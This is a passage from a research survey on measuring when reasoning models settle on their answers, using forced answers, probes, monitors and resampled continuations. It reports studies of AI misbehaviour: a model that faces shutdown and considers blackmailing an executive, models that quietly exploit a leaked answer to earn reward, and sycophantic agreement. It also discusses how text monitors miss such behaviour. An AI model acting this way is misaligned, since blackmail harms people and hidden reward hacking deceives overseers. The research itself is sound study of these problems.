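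Suppose that a trace contains *m* switches, and that each falls independently and with equal probability anywhere along its length. The last switch falls within the first fraction *x* of the trace only if all *m* switches do, which has probability *x<sup>m</sup>*. The average position of the last switch is therefore *m*/(*m* + 1), and the expected share of the trace after it is

1/(*m* + 1).

The probability that a share of at least *s* remains is (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>. This gives the length at which a tail becomes surprising in a single trace:

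| Switches in the trace | Expected share after the last switch | Share that chance would exceed only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |

If the answer switches only once in a trace, chance alone would on average leave it unchanged for the second half. An unchanged second half after ten switches would be strong evidence that the switches cluster early.

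When a trace has few cuts, the expected tail is shorter. With *n* steps of equal length and at most one switch per step, the expected share is

(*n* − *m*) / (*n*(*m* + 1)).

The nine-sentence example used earlier to compare definitions of commitment has five switches. This formula gives an expected tail of 7%, while the simpler one gives 17%. The actual tail was two of the nine sentences, or 22%. A tail of at least two sentences would occur by chance in one case out of six, so even a tail three times the expected length is weak evidence in such a short trace.

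The benchmark applies to one trace at a time, so a published average should not be put into the formula. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B switched an average of 7.15 times per trace. Since 19.4% of traces had no switch, the others averaged about 8.9. Putting 8.9 into the formula gives a tail of 10%. The observed tail was 42.6%, so this mistake makes the evidence for early commitment look overwhelming.

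However, traces with few switches have much longer expected tails, so applying the formula to the average number of switches can underestimate the average tail. If half of the traces switched once and half switched 17 times, the average would be nine switches and the formula would give 10%. The correct expectation is the average of 50% and 5.6%, or about 28%. An extreme mixture could even account for the whole tail of 42.6%, if about 85% of the switching traces switched once and the rest switched more than 50 times. Such a mixture is unlikely, but the averages alone cannot rule it out.

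Switches also cluster, because a model that briefly leaves an answer and returns to it makes two switches close together. Eight switches in four tight pairs behave more like four independent switches, so the tail expected by chance is about 20% instead of 11%. Datta and colleagues found an average of 3.4 such brief departures per trace for Qwen3-4B on mathematics, so this correction could be large.

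If switches fell at random, a trace with at least one switch would have an expected tail of at most half its length, so the expected average over any mix of such traces could not exceed 50%. On search queries, the raw tails of the three smaller Qwen models averaged 54–65% over several hundred traces each, so their switches must have tended to come early. On multiple-choice questions no model's average raw tail reached 50%, and on mathematics the longest barely passed it, so a proper test there would need the number of switches in each trace.

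Smoothed tails need more caution, because smoothing deletes brief late switches and so can lengthen the tail. Some smoothed tails are well above half, with Qwen3-30B-A3B reaching 70% on mathematics. A fair test would apply the same smoothing to trajectories with randomly placed switches. The benchmark also doesn't apply to traces with no switch, since they have no last switch to measure from.

### Difficulty or model family

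Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the jump depends mainly on the model family, because the ranges for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b did not overlap on any of the four benchmarks. They contrast this with concurrent work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models reason more after they already have their answer when the question is easier.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed many of the easiest ones. The remaining questions span a narrower range of difficulty, so any effect of difficulty is harder to detect.

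The studies also measured different things. Boppana and colleagues compared what a reader could infer from the written reasoning with the answer they could already extract from the model. Scalena and colleagues measured the position of the jump as a share of the trace, which can hide the effect of difficulty. If a model settles after 400 of 1,000 tokens on an easy question and after 2,000 of 5,000 on a hard one, the share is 40% both times, even though the model took five times as long to settle on the hard question. If another model also settles after 400 tokens but then writes 1,600 tokens of checks, its share is 20%, so it appears to commit earlier when it only writes more afterwards.

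This habit may depend on settings as well as on the model. On Datta and colleagues' mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 307 tokens after its last change of answer at medium effort (25% of the trace) and 824 at high effort (40%). Scalena and colleagues ran the same model at medium effort, which could partly explain why it appeared to settle late.

Reasoning seems to change answers most on moderately hard questions, which a model cannot answer at once but can work out. On ARC Easy the answer hardly ever changed because the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam the answer often stayed the same even though it was wrong. A study that compares easy questions with moderately hard ones may therefore find that answers settle later on harder questions, while one that compares moderately hard questions with nearly impossible ones may find that they settle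 earlier.

Which questions fall in that middle range depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, and that models also relied less on it for easier addition problems. An apparent difference between model families can therefore reflect how hard the questions are for each model. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give every model the same questions, keep the traces that start with the right answer, and grade difficulty by each model's accuracy without reasoning.

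## Comparisons with probes, monitors and edited traces

The point at which forced answers settle reflects a model's own deliberation only if those answers reveal choices the model already held. Interrupting the model might instead produce the choice, just as a customer questioned too early might name whichever stereo is nearest.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, compared two wordings of the request for an answer while keeping the prefix the same. They tested 46,360 points in mathematics traces from two models, allowing at most 32 tokens for each answer. Early in a trace, the wording often determined which answer appeared. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Their accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points, so neither was clearly better.

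Disagreement doesn't prove that the model had no preference. It may have been almost evenly split between two answers, so that a slight change of wording changed which one it gave. Mathematics problems also have many possible wrong answers, so two guesses will seldom match.

Repeating the same request is less informative. On one problem, the model answered 37 at ten consecutive cuts before its reasoning reached the correct answer, 46. Two annotators read 134 cases in which successive forced answers had agreed on a wrong result. They judged that the model had settled on that result in 24.6% of cases, that it had not converged in 56.7%, and that the answer format had caused the error in 18.7%. All the cases came from one model, and all were errors.

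### Three ways to predict the final choice

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared forced answers with two methods that leave the reasoning uninterrupted. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions, all with four options, came from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall. Each method had to predict the model's own final choice, right or wrong, from a prefix:

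- **Probe.** A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. This one, an attention probe, learns which tokens in the prefix matter most, combines their activations and gives each option a probability.
- **Forced answer.** The researchers read the probabilities of the four letters for the first token after the cue, so the model could not write any further reasoning first.
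- **Monitor.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the prefix and named the option that the reasoning seemed to favour. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear direction.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the beginning, while the monitor did so only later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved gradually.

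They summarize the contrast by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rises along the trace:

| Model and questions | Difference in slope, probe and monitor | Difference in slope, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

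These are easy to mistake for gaps in accuracy. Let *f*(*t*) be the accuracy of forced answers and *m*(*t*) that of the monitor, with *t* running from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end. If the monitor's curve is steeper throughout, the average difference in slope is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (*m*′(*t*) − *f*′(*t*)) d*t* = [*f*(0) − *m*(0)] − [*f*(1) − *m*(1)].

This difference is the amount by which the forced answer's lead over the monitor shrinks during the trace. The value of 0.505 means that R1's forced answers lost a lead of about 50 percentage points on recall questions, while 0.010 means that the lead barely changed on hard science questions. Even a constant lead of 20 points would give a value of zero, and forced answers were somewhat ahead of the monitor on GPQA Diamond. The near-zero value is specific to R1. For GPT-OSS, the difference on hard questions was more than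 half as large as on recall questions.

The monitor's instructions partly explain its low scores at early cuts. A reply of "N/A" can't match the final choice, so a monitor that often gives this reply scores poorly even if the text contains some indication of the answer.

The probe used no answer cue, so its early success on recall questions suggests that the cue did not create the preference. But when the probe and the forced answer disagreed early in recall traces, the forced answer was right more often for R1, while the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS.

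### What a probe can detect

A probe might predict a choice that the model has not yet made. If the wording of a question points towards one option, the probe could learn that connection and base its prediction partly on the wording. As a check, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels. It was right 28% of the time, compared with 88% for the real probe. This check is weak because random labels contain no pattern that could help with new questions, so the probe trained on them would have scored close to chance whether or not the real probe relied on wording.

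Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise another possibility, that a probe picks up the next candidate answer the model will mention, which may not be the one it will choose. When a model is about to name a candidate, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name.

One experiment used artificial puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the time. It examined the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, in traces where the model had not yet named the right one. At that token, a probe trained to identify the candidate the model would mention next was right 96.6% of the time. A probe of the same design trained to identify the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens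 before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

The result was different for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where an attention probe covering the whole prefix decoded both the next mention and the final answer, and the final answer much better. Han and colleagues can't say why the results differed, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments. The MMLU experiment is much closer to Boppana and colleagues' set-up, so it supports their view that the probe detected information about the final choice, but it does not show that the model had decided. Showing that would require altering the activations and checking whether the choice changed as predicted. Han and colleagues tried this, but their experiment failed its own validity checks.

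### When forced answers fall behind the probe

Boppana and colleagues also tested four distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate its output. On MMLU-Redux, in the two smallest models, the probe predicted the final choice better than forced answers did throughout the trace. In the two larger models, the methods were about equally accurate for the first half of the trace. The probe then improved while forced answers got worse.

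It would be strange if more reasoning made a model less certain of its eventual choice, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that the cue to answer early only makes it look that way. Closing the reasoning abruptly and starting an answer on the model's behalf produces text that the model would not have written, and a small model may handle unfamiliar text badly. They also suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model may rely too heavily on whatever it is considering when its reasoning is cut off. If it is examining option C, it may answer C even though it was about to reject that option.

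Their data don't distinguish between these explanations. The probe also has an advantage because it was trained on each model's own traces, while the models had no comparable training in responding to the cue. Researchers could measure the cue's effect by applying it after the model finishes reasoning on its own, then comparing the forced answer with the model's ordinary one. Apart from sampling noise, any difference must come from the cue, because no reasoning is missing.

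### Reconsiderations and shifts in confidence

If the probe tracks the model's confidence, it can help show whether phrases such as "let me reconsider" reflect real doubt. Boppana and colleagues classed a trace as high-confidence if the probe assigned the trace's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. This applied to 215 of R1's 522 recall traces. Reconsiderations made up 1.5% of steps in those traces and 3.3% in the others. When sudden realizations and backtracking were included, the figures were 2.0% and 4.5%. GPT-OSS showed a similar contrast, at 5.3% and 9.6%.

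Expressions of doubt are thus about half as common when the probe is confident throughout. This difference is much too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Question difficulty may also explain part of the difference, since harder questions could both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to write more corrections.

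The timing of written reconsiderations is less clear. Boppana and colleagues identified points where the probability of the leading answer changed by at least 20 percentage points between consecutive steps, then checked whether the model expressed doubt within the next ten steps. In R1's recall traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift. This pattern disappeared on GPQA Diamond, and the order of events varied for GPT-OSS. The results also changed with the window size and threshold. A written reconsideration is therefore an unreliable sign that the forced answer has just changed or is about to change.

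### Altering the numbers in a trace

Researchers can also edit the text and see whether the answer stays the same. Scalena and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. They split each trace at the sentence where confidence rose most, picked a fixed share of the numbers at random, changed each by one to five, and forced an answer.

| Numbers altered | Answer survives: early part altered | Answer survives: tail altered |
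|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that the early part of the chain of thought shapes the answer and that the tail has little or no effect on it. But when they altered the early part, they also deleted the tail, so the model saw only a damaged prefix, whereas they left the whole early part intact when they altered the tail. Part of the difference may arise because the model could use the intact early part to recover from errors in the tail. A fairer comparison would include a condition that alters the early part and keeps the tail.

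In every trace analysed, the undamaged early part alone was enough to reproduce the answer, but adding a tail with half its numbers altered changed the answer in 28% of cases. So the model uses the later text when it answers, and an intact tail may appear to have no effect because it agrees with what came before.

### Answers stated in the text

Edits can have a large effect simply because they change a stated answer. Garcia showed this with worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Altering the last third of these solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line and repeated the test on the same 300 problems, accuracy fell by 4 points, from 96% to 92%. From the first test alone, a researcher might have concluded that the crucial calculations came last.

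In another test, Garcia kept the correct reasoning and put a wrong answer at the end. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. The smaller models evidently tended to copy the answer even when the reasoning contradicted it.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports much less copying. Showing a model the reasoning still helped after the researchers deleted every sentence that declared an answer. When they changed cues in the text to favour a wrong answer, the model followed them only 6–8% of the time. Copying therefore seems to depend on the model and on how the text presents the answer.

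This may affect Scalena and colleagues' comparison. If a trace states its answer in the sentence where confidence jumps, altering the early part can corrupt that statement, while altering the tail leaves it intact. Garcia did not test gpt-oss-20b, so the size of the effect in that model is unknown.

Ordinary truncation has the same weakness. If a prefix contains "so the result is 37", a model forced to answer may say 37 only because it is repeating that statement. Researchers could delete such statements from the prefix and force the answer again. If the answer stays the same, either the rest of the reasoning supports it or the model did not need the reasoning. Forcing an answer from an empty prefix helps to distinguish these two cases.

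### A hint in the prompt

If forced answers show when an answer becomes available, putting the answer in the prompt should make the curve rise earlier. Shen and colleagues tested this on 50 GSM8K problems with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-3B. They gave the model each problem once as usual and once with the line "Hint: the answer is X", where X was the correct answer. They again define commitment as the first point where the forced answer matches the final answer.

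The model's median commitment point was 72.7% of the way through the trace without the hint and 3.2% with it. The model committed later without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. If we pick one trace of each kind at random, the probability that the model committed later in the one without the hint is about 0.88, counting ties as half. Wrong answers alone don't explain the difference, because this probability rose to 0.93 among the 40 problems the model solved both with and without the hint.

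So the curve moves in the right direction. The test is less informative about whether forced answers reflect a choice the model has already made, because Shen and colleagues left the hint in the prompt when they forced the answers. The model could copy the hint at any truncation point, whether or not its reasoning relied on it. They accept this and say their measure shows when the prompt and prefix together are enough to produce the final answer.

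A stricter test would remove the hint before forcing the answer, so that an early match would have to come from the reasoning written so far. Another would use hints that the model ends up rejecting. In four cases, the model finished with a wrong answer despite the correct hint, and the median date of commitment was the end of the trace. If the early forced answers in such cases repeat the hint, they reflect the prompt more than the model's eventual choice, but four cases are too few to settle the question.

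*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a related test to detect models that exploit a leaked answer without disclosing it. The test measures how early a truncated trace earns the reward for a correct solution. Models that used a leaked answer, hidden for example in the problem's ID number, earned high rewards after a small fraction of their reasoning. The method detected them much better than a monitor that read the text.

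### The response-signal method

Psychologists faced the same problem with the response-signal method, in which a subject starts a task and must answer as soon as a signal appears. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, explains that an early signal cuts processing short and forces an answer based on partial information. If the signal comes late, subjects may already have decided and be waiting for it. An accuracy curve from this method can therefore combine pure guesses, answers based on partial information and finished decisions.

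Meyer, Irwin and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action*, introduced a way to separate them. They mixed ordinary trials, in which subjects answered when ready, with trials in which a signal might interrupt them. Subjects couldn't tell in advance which type they faced, so they had to start every trial in the same way. The analysis treats an interrupted trial as a race between the normal process and a guess that the signal sets off. Let *w* be the probability that the normal process finishes first, *a<sub>n</sub>* its accuracy and *a<sub>g</sub>* the accuracy of the guesses. Accuracy on signal trials is then

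*a<sub>s</sub>* = *w a<sub>n</sub>* + (1 − *w*) *a<sub>g</sub>*, which gives *a<sub>g</sub>* = (*a<sub>s</sub>* − *w a<sub>n</sub>*) / (1 − *w*).

The ordinary trials show how accurate finished decisions are and how long they take. If the two processes run independently, comparing response times on the two types of trial gives *w*. The remaining unknown is the accuracy of people who had not finished.

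In experiments described in *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988), subjects judged whether a string of letters such as MAID or BROP was a word. The accuracy of their guesses rose steadily to nearly 85%, compared with about 95% for finished decisions. They apparently gathered information gradually. When subjects judged whether two strings were of the same type (both words or both non-words), the accuracy of their guesses stayed near chance for a long time and then levelled off at about 68%. This suggests a process with distinct steps, although Ratcliff showed that a continuous process with random drift can also produce an apparent plateau.

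The raw accuracy curve could not have supported either conclusion because, like an averaged answer-by-step curve, it can hide sudden jumps in individual trials.

### What the mixture means for model curves

Suppose that forced answers to four-option questions are right 60% of the time at some cut. In 40% of the traces the model has already finished deciding, and those answers are right 95% of the time. Accuracy in the other traces is then (0.60 − 0.40 × 0.95)/0.60, or about 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. The overall figure of 60% therefore greatly overstates how informative unfinished reasoning is.

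Model data make part of this analysis easier because a researcher can see how each interrupted trace continued and doesn't have to infer the share of finished traces from separate trials. Deciding what counts as finished is harder, since a model often keeps writing after its answer has settled, whereas a person marks the choice by pressing a key. If the researcher uses the point at which a monitor can first identify the answer, many of R1's recall traces will count as unfinished even though the probe and the forced answer already match the final choice. The researcher will then overestimate how much partial information contributes.

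A forced answer can also reflect reasoning the model does after the cut, which is called reasoning leakage. Boppana and colleagues largely avoid this by using single-token answers, but their method relies on a cue that the smaller models may have handled badly.

Partial information can still amount to a real preference. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), answers forced before any reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67% of forecasting questions. On those questions, reasoning mainly made the leading candidate more probable. A forced answer there reflects a preference the model already had, though a weaker one than it would have after reasoning.

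The distinction matters for the economists' tests because a change from one guess to another does not reveal a preference. A model that guesses B, then C, then B again has not contradicted itself, because it never compared the options. Researchers could accept a provisional choice only when two differently worded cues produce the same answer. That would remove many guesses, but it would also remove cases where two answers are nearly tied, where a change of preference is most likely.

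## Fresh continuations and fixed groups of traces

If two differently worded cues produce the same answer, the model gives that answer reliably at that point, but it might still have dropped the answer a few sentences later. To find out, a researcher has to let the model continue reasoning from the same prefix, preferably several times, because each continuation can end differently.

### Stopping now or going on

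Zhou and colleagues do this to compare the accuracy of the forced answer (stop-now accuracy, *π<sub>t</sub>*) with the accuracy the model reaches when it continues reasoning from the same cut (finish accuracy, *Φ<sub>t</sub>*).

Researchers often train probes to predict whether a trace will end correctly, which amounts to estimating finish accuracy. Even a perfect forecast of this kind can't show whether further reasoning helps. Suppose that finish accuracy is 60% and that the next block of reasoning will take it to either 80% or 40%. These outcomes must be equally likely, because the current figure is already an average over everything the model might write next:

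*Φ<sub>t</sub>* = E[*Φ<sub>t+1</sub>* | everything written up to step *t*].

An exact forecast already includes any rise that could be predicted. Finish accuracy can rise or fall sharply within a trace, but its expected next change is always zero, whether the model tends to improve its answers or spoil them. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

Stop-now accuracy can drift in a predictable direction. At the end of the trace the forced answer is the final answer, so both quantities equal 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Finish accuracy at step *t* is therefore the stop-now accuracy that we should expect at the end, which gives

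*π<sub>t</sub>* − *Φ<sub>t</sub>* = −E[total change in stop-now accuracy from step *t* to the end].

The left-hand side is also the accuracy gained by stopping at step *t*. Stopping helps only where the model's current answer would get worse on average if it continued reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second, so stopping gains 25 percentage points in the first and loses 25 in the second. The forecasts can also match at every earlier step. If both traces end at step 2, where chance alone decides whether the answer is right, finish accuracy is 50% at steps 0 and 1 in both, while stop-now accuracy moves from 50% to 75% in one and from 50% to 25% in the other.

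These identities hold exactly only if the cue does not distort the answer at the end of the trace and the forecast uses the whole prefix. Boppana and colleagues suspected that the cue does distort answers in small models. Zhou and colleagues trained probes for finish accuracy that moved in partly predictable ways, but could not tell whether the probes had lost information or were inaccurate. Counting how fresh continuations end avoids this problem.

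### How often continuing loses a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues took every trace in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They drew four fresh continuations from the first cut in each trace that produced a correct answer, 379 cuts in all. If a continuation reached the overall limit of 4,096 tokens, they forced its final answer.

The continuations ended with the correct answer 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At least two lost it at 13 points, including three where all four did.

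The experiment measures how reliably the model keeps a correct answer once it has one. It does not measure the average effect of further reasoning, because the forced answer was correct at every selected point and continuing could only preserve it or lose it. An average would also have to include points where the forced answer is wrong and continuing might correct it.

The selection of points did not depend on how each original trace ended. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. Those 12 points, about 3% of the total, account for nearly half of the continuations that lost the correct answer. A researcher who studied only traces that went wrong would therefore greatly overestimate the risk of continuing.

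The losses also recur on the same problems. In a separate run, Zhou and colleagues drew eight new traces for each of 367 problems, and 3.4% of these 2,936 traces had a correct answer early but finished with a wrong one. If every problem were equally likely to produce such a trace, about 89 problems should have produced at least one, but only 57 did. Ten problems produced 40% of these traces, and on five problems at least five of the eight traces lost a correct answer.

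Whether the model loses an answer therefore depends partly on the problem. Some problems may have an attractive mistake that the model tends to make if it reasons for long enough. A few problems could then account for most of the apparent violations of sequential search in the economists' tests, so researchers should report results by problem as well as by trace.

### A wrong answer inserted into the reasoning

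When Zhou and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the reasoning at 90 of these points, most forced answers changed, but final accuracy hardly changed and only 5.0% of continuations ended with the inserted answer. In 60 cases the wrong answer was one the model had given to the same problem in another trace, and in the other 30 it was the correct answer plus one.

A second version of the experiment suggests why. Here the inserted sentence announced a mistake and proposed starting again, but named no alternative.

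| Inserted sentence | Forced answers correct | Continuations correct | Continuations correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a mistake and names a wrong answer | 32.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Announces a mistake only | 91.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% |

Expressing doubt hardly changed the forced answer, but naming a number changed it in most cases. This looks more like copying than a loss of confidence in the earlier work. Garcia found copying in models of similar size.

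A forced answer can therefore change without the model's decision changing. A trajectory that went from the correct answer to the inserted one and back would violate sequential search, even though the model had hardly become less likely to finish with the correct answer. A researcher can check any switch in the same way, by drawing continuations just before and just after it. If the model is still as likely to finish with the old answer, only the forced answer has changed. This check needs no answer key, because the researcher can count how often continuations end with a particular answer, whether or not it is correct.

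The result may overstate how firmly models keep their answers, since the researchers wrote the sentence themselves. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared inserted sentences with ones the model produced. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and finds evidence of an executive's affair that it could use for blackmail. They tried to deter the model from blackmail by adding sentences that expressed, for instance, doubt or ethical concern.

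Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other traces had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The effect was much larger when the researchers sampled possible next sentences from the model at that point and kept one with the intended meaning, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit the preceding reasoning. The model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may have recovered for the same reason, and a doubt it raised itself might have led it further astray.

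### What immediate forcing misses

A forced answer can also stay the same while the model's chance of reaching the correct answer changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in four-digit binary and the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count.

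In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. It gets 419,430 in sentences 20 to 33 and 19 in sentences 34 to 41. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 continuations at each sentence. The share that ended correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Immediate forcing missed this turning point, understandably, since at sentence 13 the model had chosen a method but had not yet carried it out.

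Continuations show when the model takes a route that leads to the answer. Forced answers show when the answer becomes available, so if we use them to date commitment, we may place it dozens of sentences after the step that made the answer likely.

The same difference appeared across 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much each sentence changed the distribution of answers. Calculations changed it most with forced answers, but with continuations, the most influential sentences were ones where the model made a plan, expressed uncertainty or went back to an earlier step. Calculations mattered less with continuations because the model would usually have done them anyway once it had a plan.

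When the researchers removed a sentence, the model could write an equivalent one in its place, and the comparison would then not show what difference the original sentence made. They therefore counted only continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning. Macar and colleagues later also excluded continuations in which the same idea reappeared anywhere afterwards.

The model solved each of the ten problems between 25% and 75% of the time, so the results may not apply to easier or harder ones. Planning may also be prominent only in mathematics. The forum post *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* applies resampling to legal reasoning and reports that the influential sentences there mostly recall facts.

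Forced answers and continuations also differ when one model receives another's reasoning. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), forced answers on AIME problems and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, remained poor until the receiving model had most of the trace. Models that could continue reasoning often did better with the same partial traces, so a prefix can contain useful work that a forced answer does not show.

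### Influence that builds up

Shen and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt made the forced answer match the final one almost immediately, but they left the hint in place when forcing the answers. Macar and colleagues ran a version that removes it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They chose 40 traces, one per question, in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

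They cut each trace after every sentence, attached the prefix to the same question without the hint, and drew 100 continuations. The model finished with the hinted answer more often as the prefix got longer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

So the early match in Shen and colleagues' experiment probably came largely from the hint in the prompt, while the hint influenced the reasoning more slowly. The comparison is indirect because the experiments used different models and questions, and only one forced the answers. *Sycophantic Anchors*, which uses over 10,000 resampled continuations to study models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion, also finds that the agreement builds gradually.

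*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures finish accuracy, which it calls the potential, with 128 continuations from each prefix. It studies correct traces on AIME 2024 problems that the model did not always solve. By the paper's criteria, finish accuracy rose steadily in only 15–45% of these traces, depending on the model. Many traces contained a sharp rise, and some a sharp fall when the model pursued an unproductive idea. In 20% of the traces from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, finish accuracy stayed low until just before the end, a pattern the paper generally attributes to lucky guesses.

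They also prove that finish accuracy never falls on average across traces that end correctly, and they connect this with the idea that reasoning accumulates evidence. That seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' result that it has no predictable change, but the selection of correct traces accounts for the difference. Suppose that finish accuracy starts at 50% and that the next block takes it to 80% or 20% with equal probability. Over all traces the average stays at 50%. Of the traces that end correctly, 80% went through the good branch and 20% through the bad one, so their average after that block is

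0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

For traces that end in a wrong answer, the same calculation gives 32%. Keeping only traces that end in the right answer produces a rising curve even though no step was expected to help, so the average rise alone is not evidence about how the model reasons. The sharp rises and falls within individual traces are more informative.

### Taking the most common answer

If continuations from the same trace end differently, the original final answer is only one of several that the model might have given. To use the others, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, split each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", let the model continue from the end of every segment, and took the most common final answer.

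Across seven models, this raised accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025. Each contest has 30 problems, so the largest gains were four problems and three problems. In some traces, the model reached the correct answer from most of the intermediate points, but the original trace went wrong near the end. There must also have been cases where the original answer was right and the most common one wrong, because Hammoud and colleagues report two drops in accuracy, one of them equal to two problems. They say, however, that they saw no such case.

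Part of the gain may come from extra computation. The method uses many continuations where the baseline uses one trace, and each continuation could add up to 8,192 tokens to its prefix. A model that ran out of space in the original trace could finish in a continuation. To isolate the benefit of continuing from intermediate points, researchers would have to compare the method with a vote among complete, independent traces that use the same number of tokens in total.

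The spread of answers is informative even without voting, since answers from different points varied less on problems the model solved than on problems it failed. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a similar pattern. When a trace was cut partway through and the rest regenerated, correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. An answer that reappears in fresh continuations is thus more likely to be correct. Stability along a single trajectory of forced answers is weaker evidence, since the model may just be repeating what it has already written.

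### A shrinking group of traces

Researchers can use continuations to compare two possible futures of one trace. Many published curves instead show average accuracy at each token budget, often using only the traces that are still running. These curves commonly fall at large budgets, which may look as if long reasoning turns correct answers into wrong ones.

If four traces are still running at 2,000 tokens and three give correct forced answers, accuracy is 75%. When two of the correct traces finish, one correct and one wrong trace remain, so accuracy among the running traces falls to 50% without any answer changing.

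Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects. Let *A*(*T*) be 1 if the answer forced at budget *T* is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *M*(*T*) be its average over the traces still running at *T*. For a later budget *T*′, take the traces that last until *T*′ and look up their average accuracy at the earlier budget *T*, written *K*. Adding and subtracting *K* gives

*M*(*T*′) − *M*(*T*) = [*M*(*T*′) − *K*] + [*K* − *M*(*T*)].

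The first bracket compares the same traces at successive budgets, so only changes of answer contribute to it. The second compares two groups of traces at the same budget, which isolates the effect of some traces having finished.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 270 traces were still running at 2,048 tokens, with an accuracy of 56.7%. At 2,560 tokens, 222 were still running, with an accuracy of 51.8%. Those 222 had an accuracy of 48.2% at 2,048 tokens, so their accuracy rose by 3.6 points. The other 48 finished in between, and these figures imply that about 46 of them already had the correct answer at 2,048 tokens. Excluding them lowered the average at 2,048 tokens by 8.5 points.

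The table shows the total of such changes from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, except in the last row. All figures are percentage points, and the problems come from MATH-500 unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Model | Change in the published kind of curve | Change within the same traces | Effect of traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
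| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
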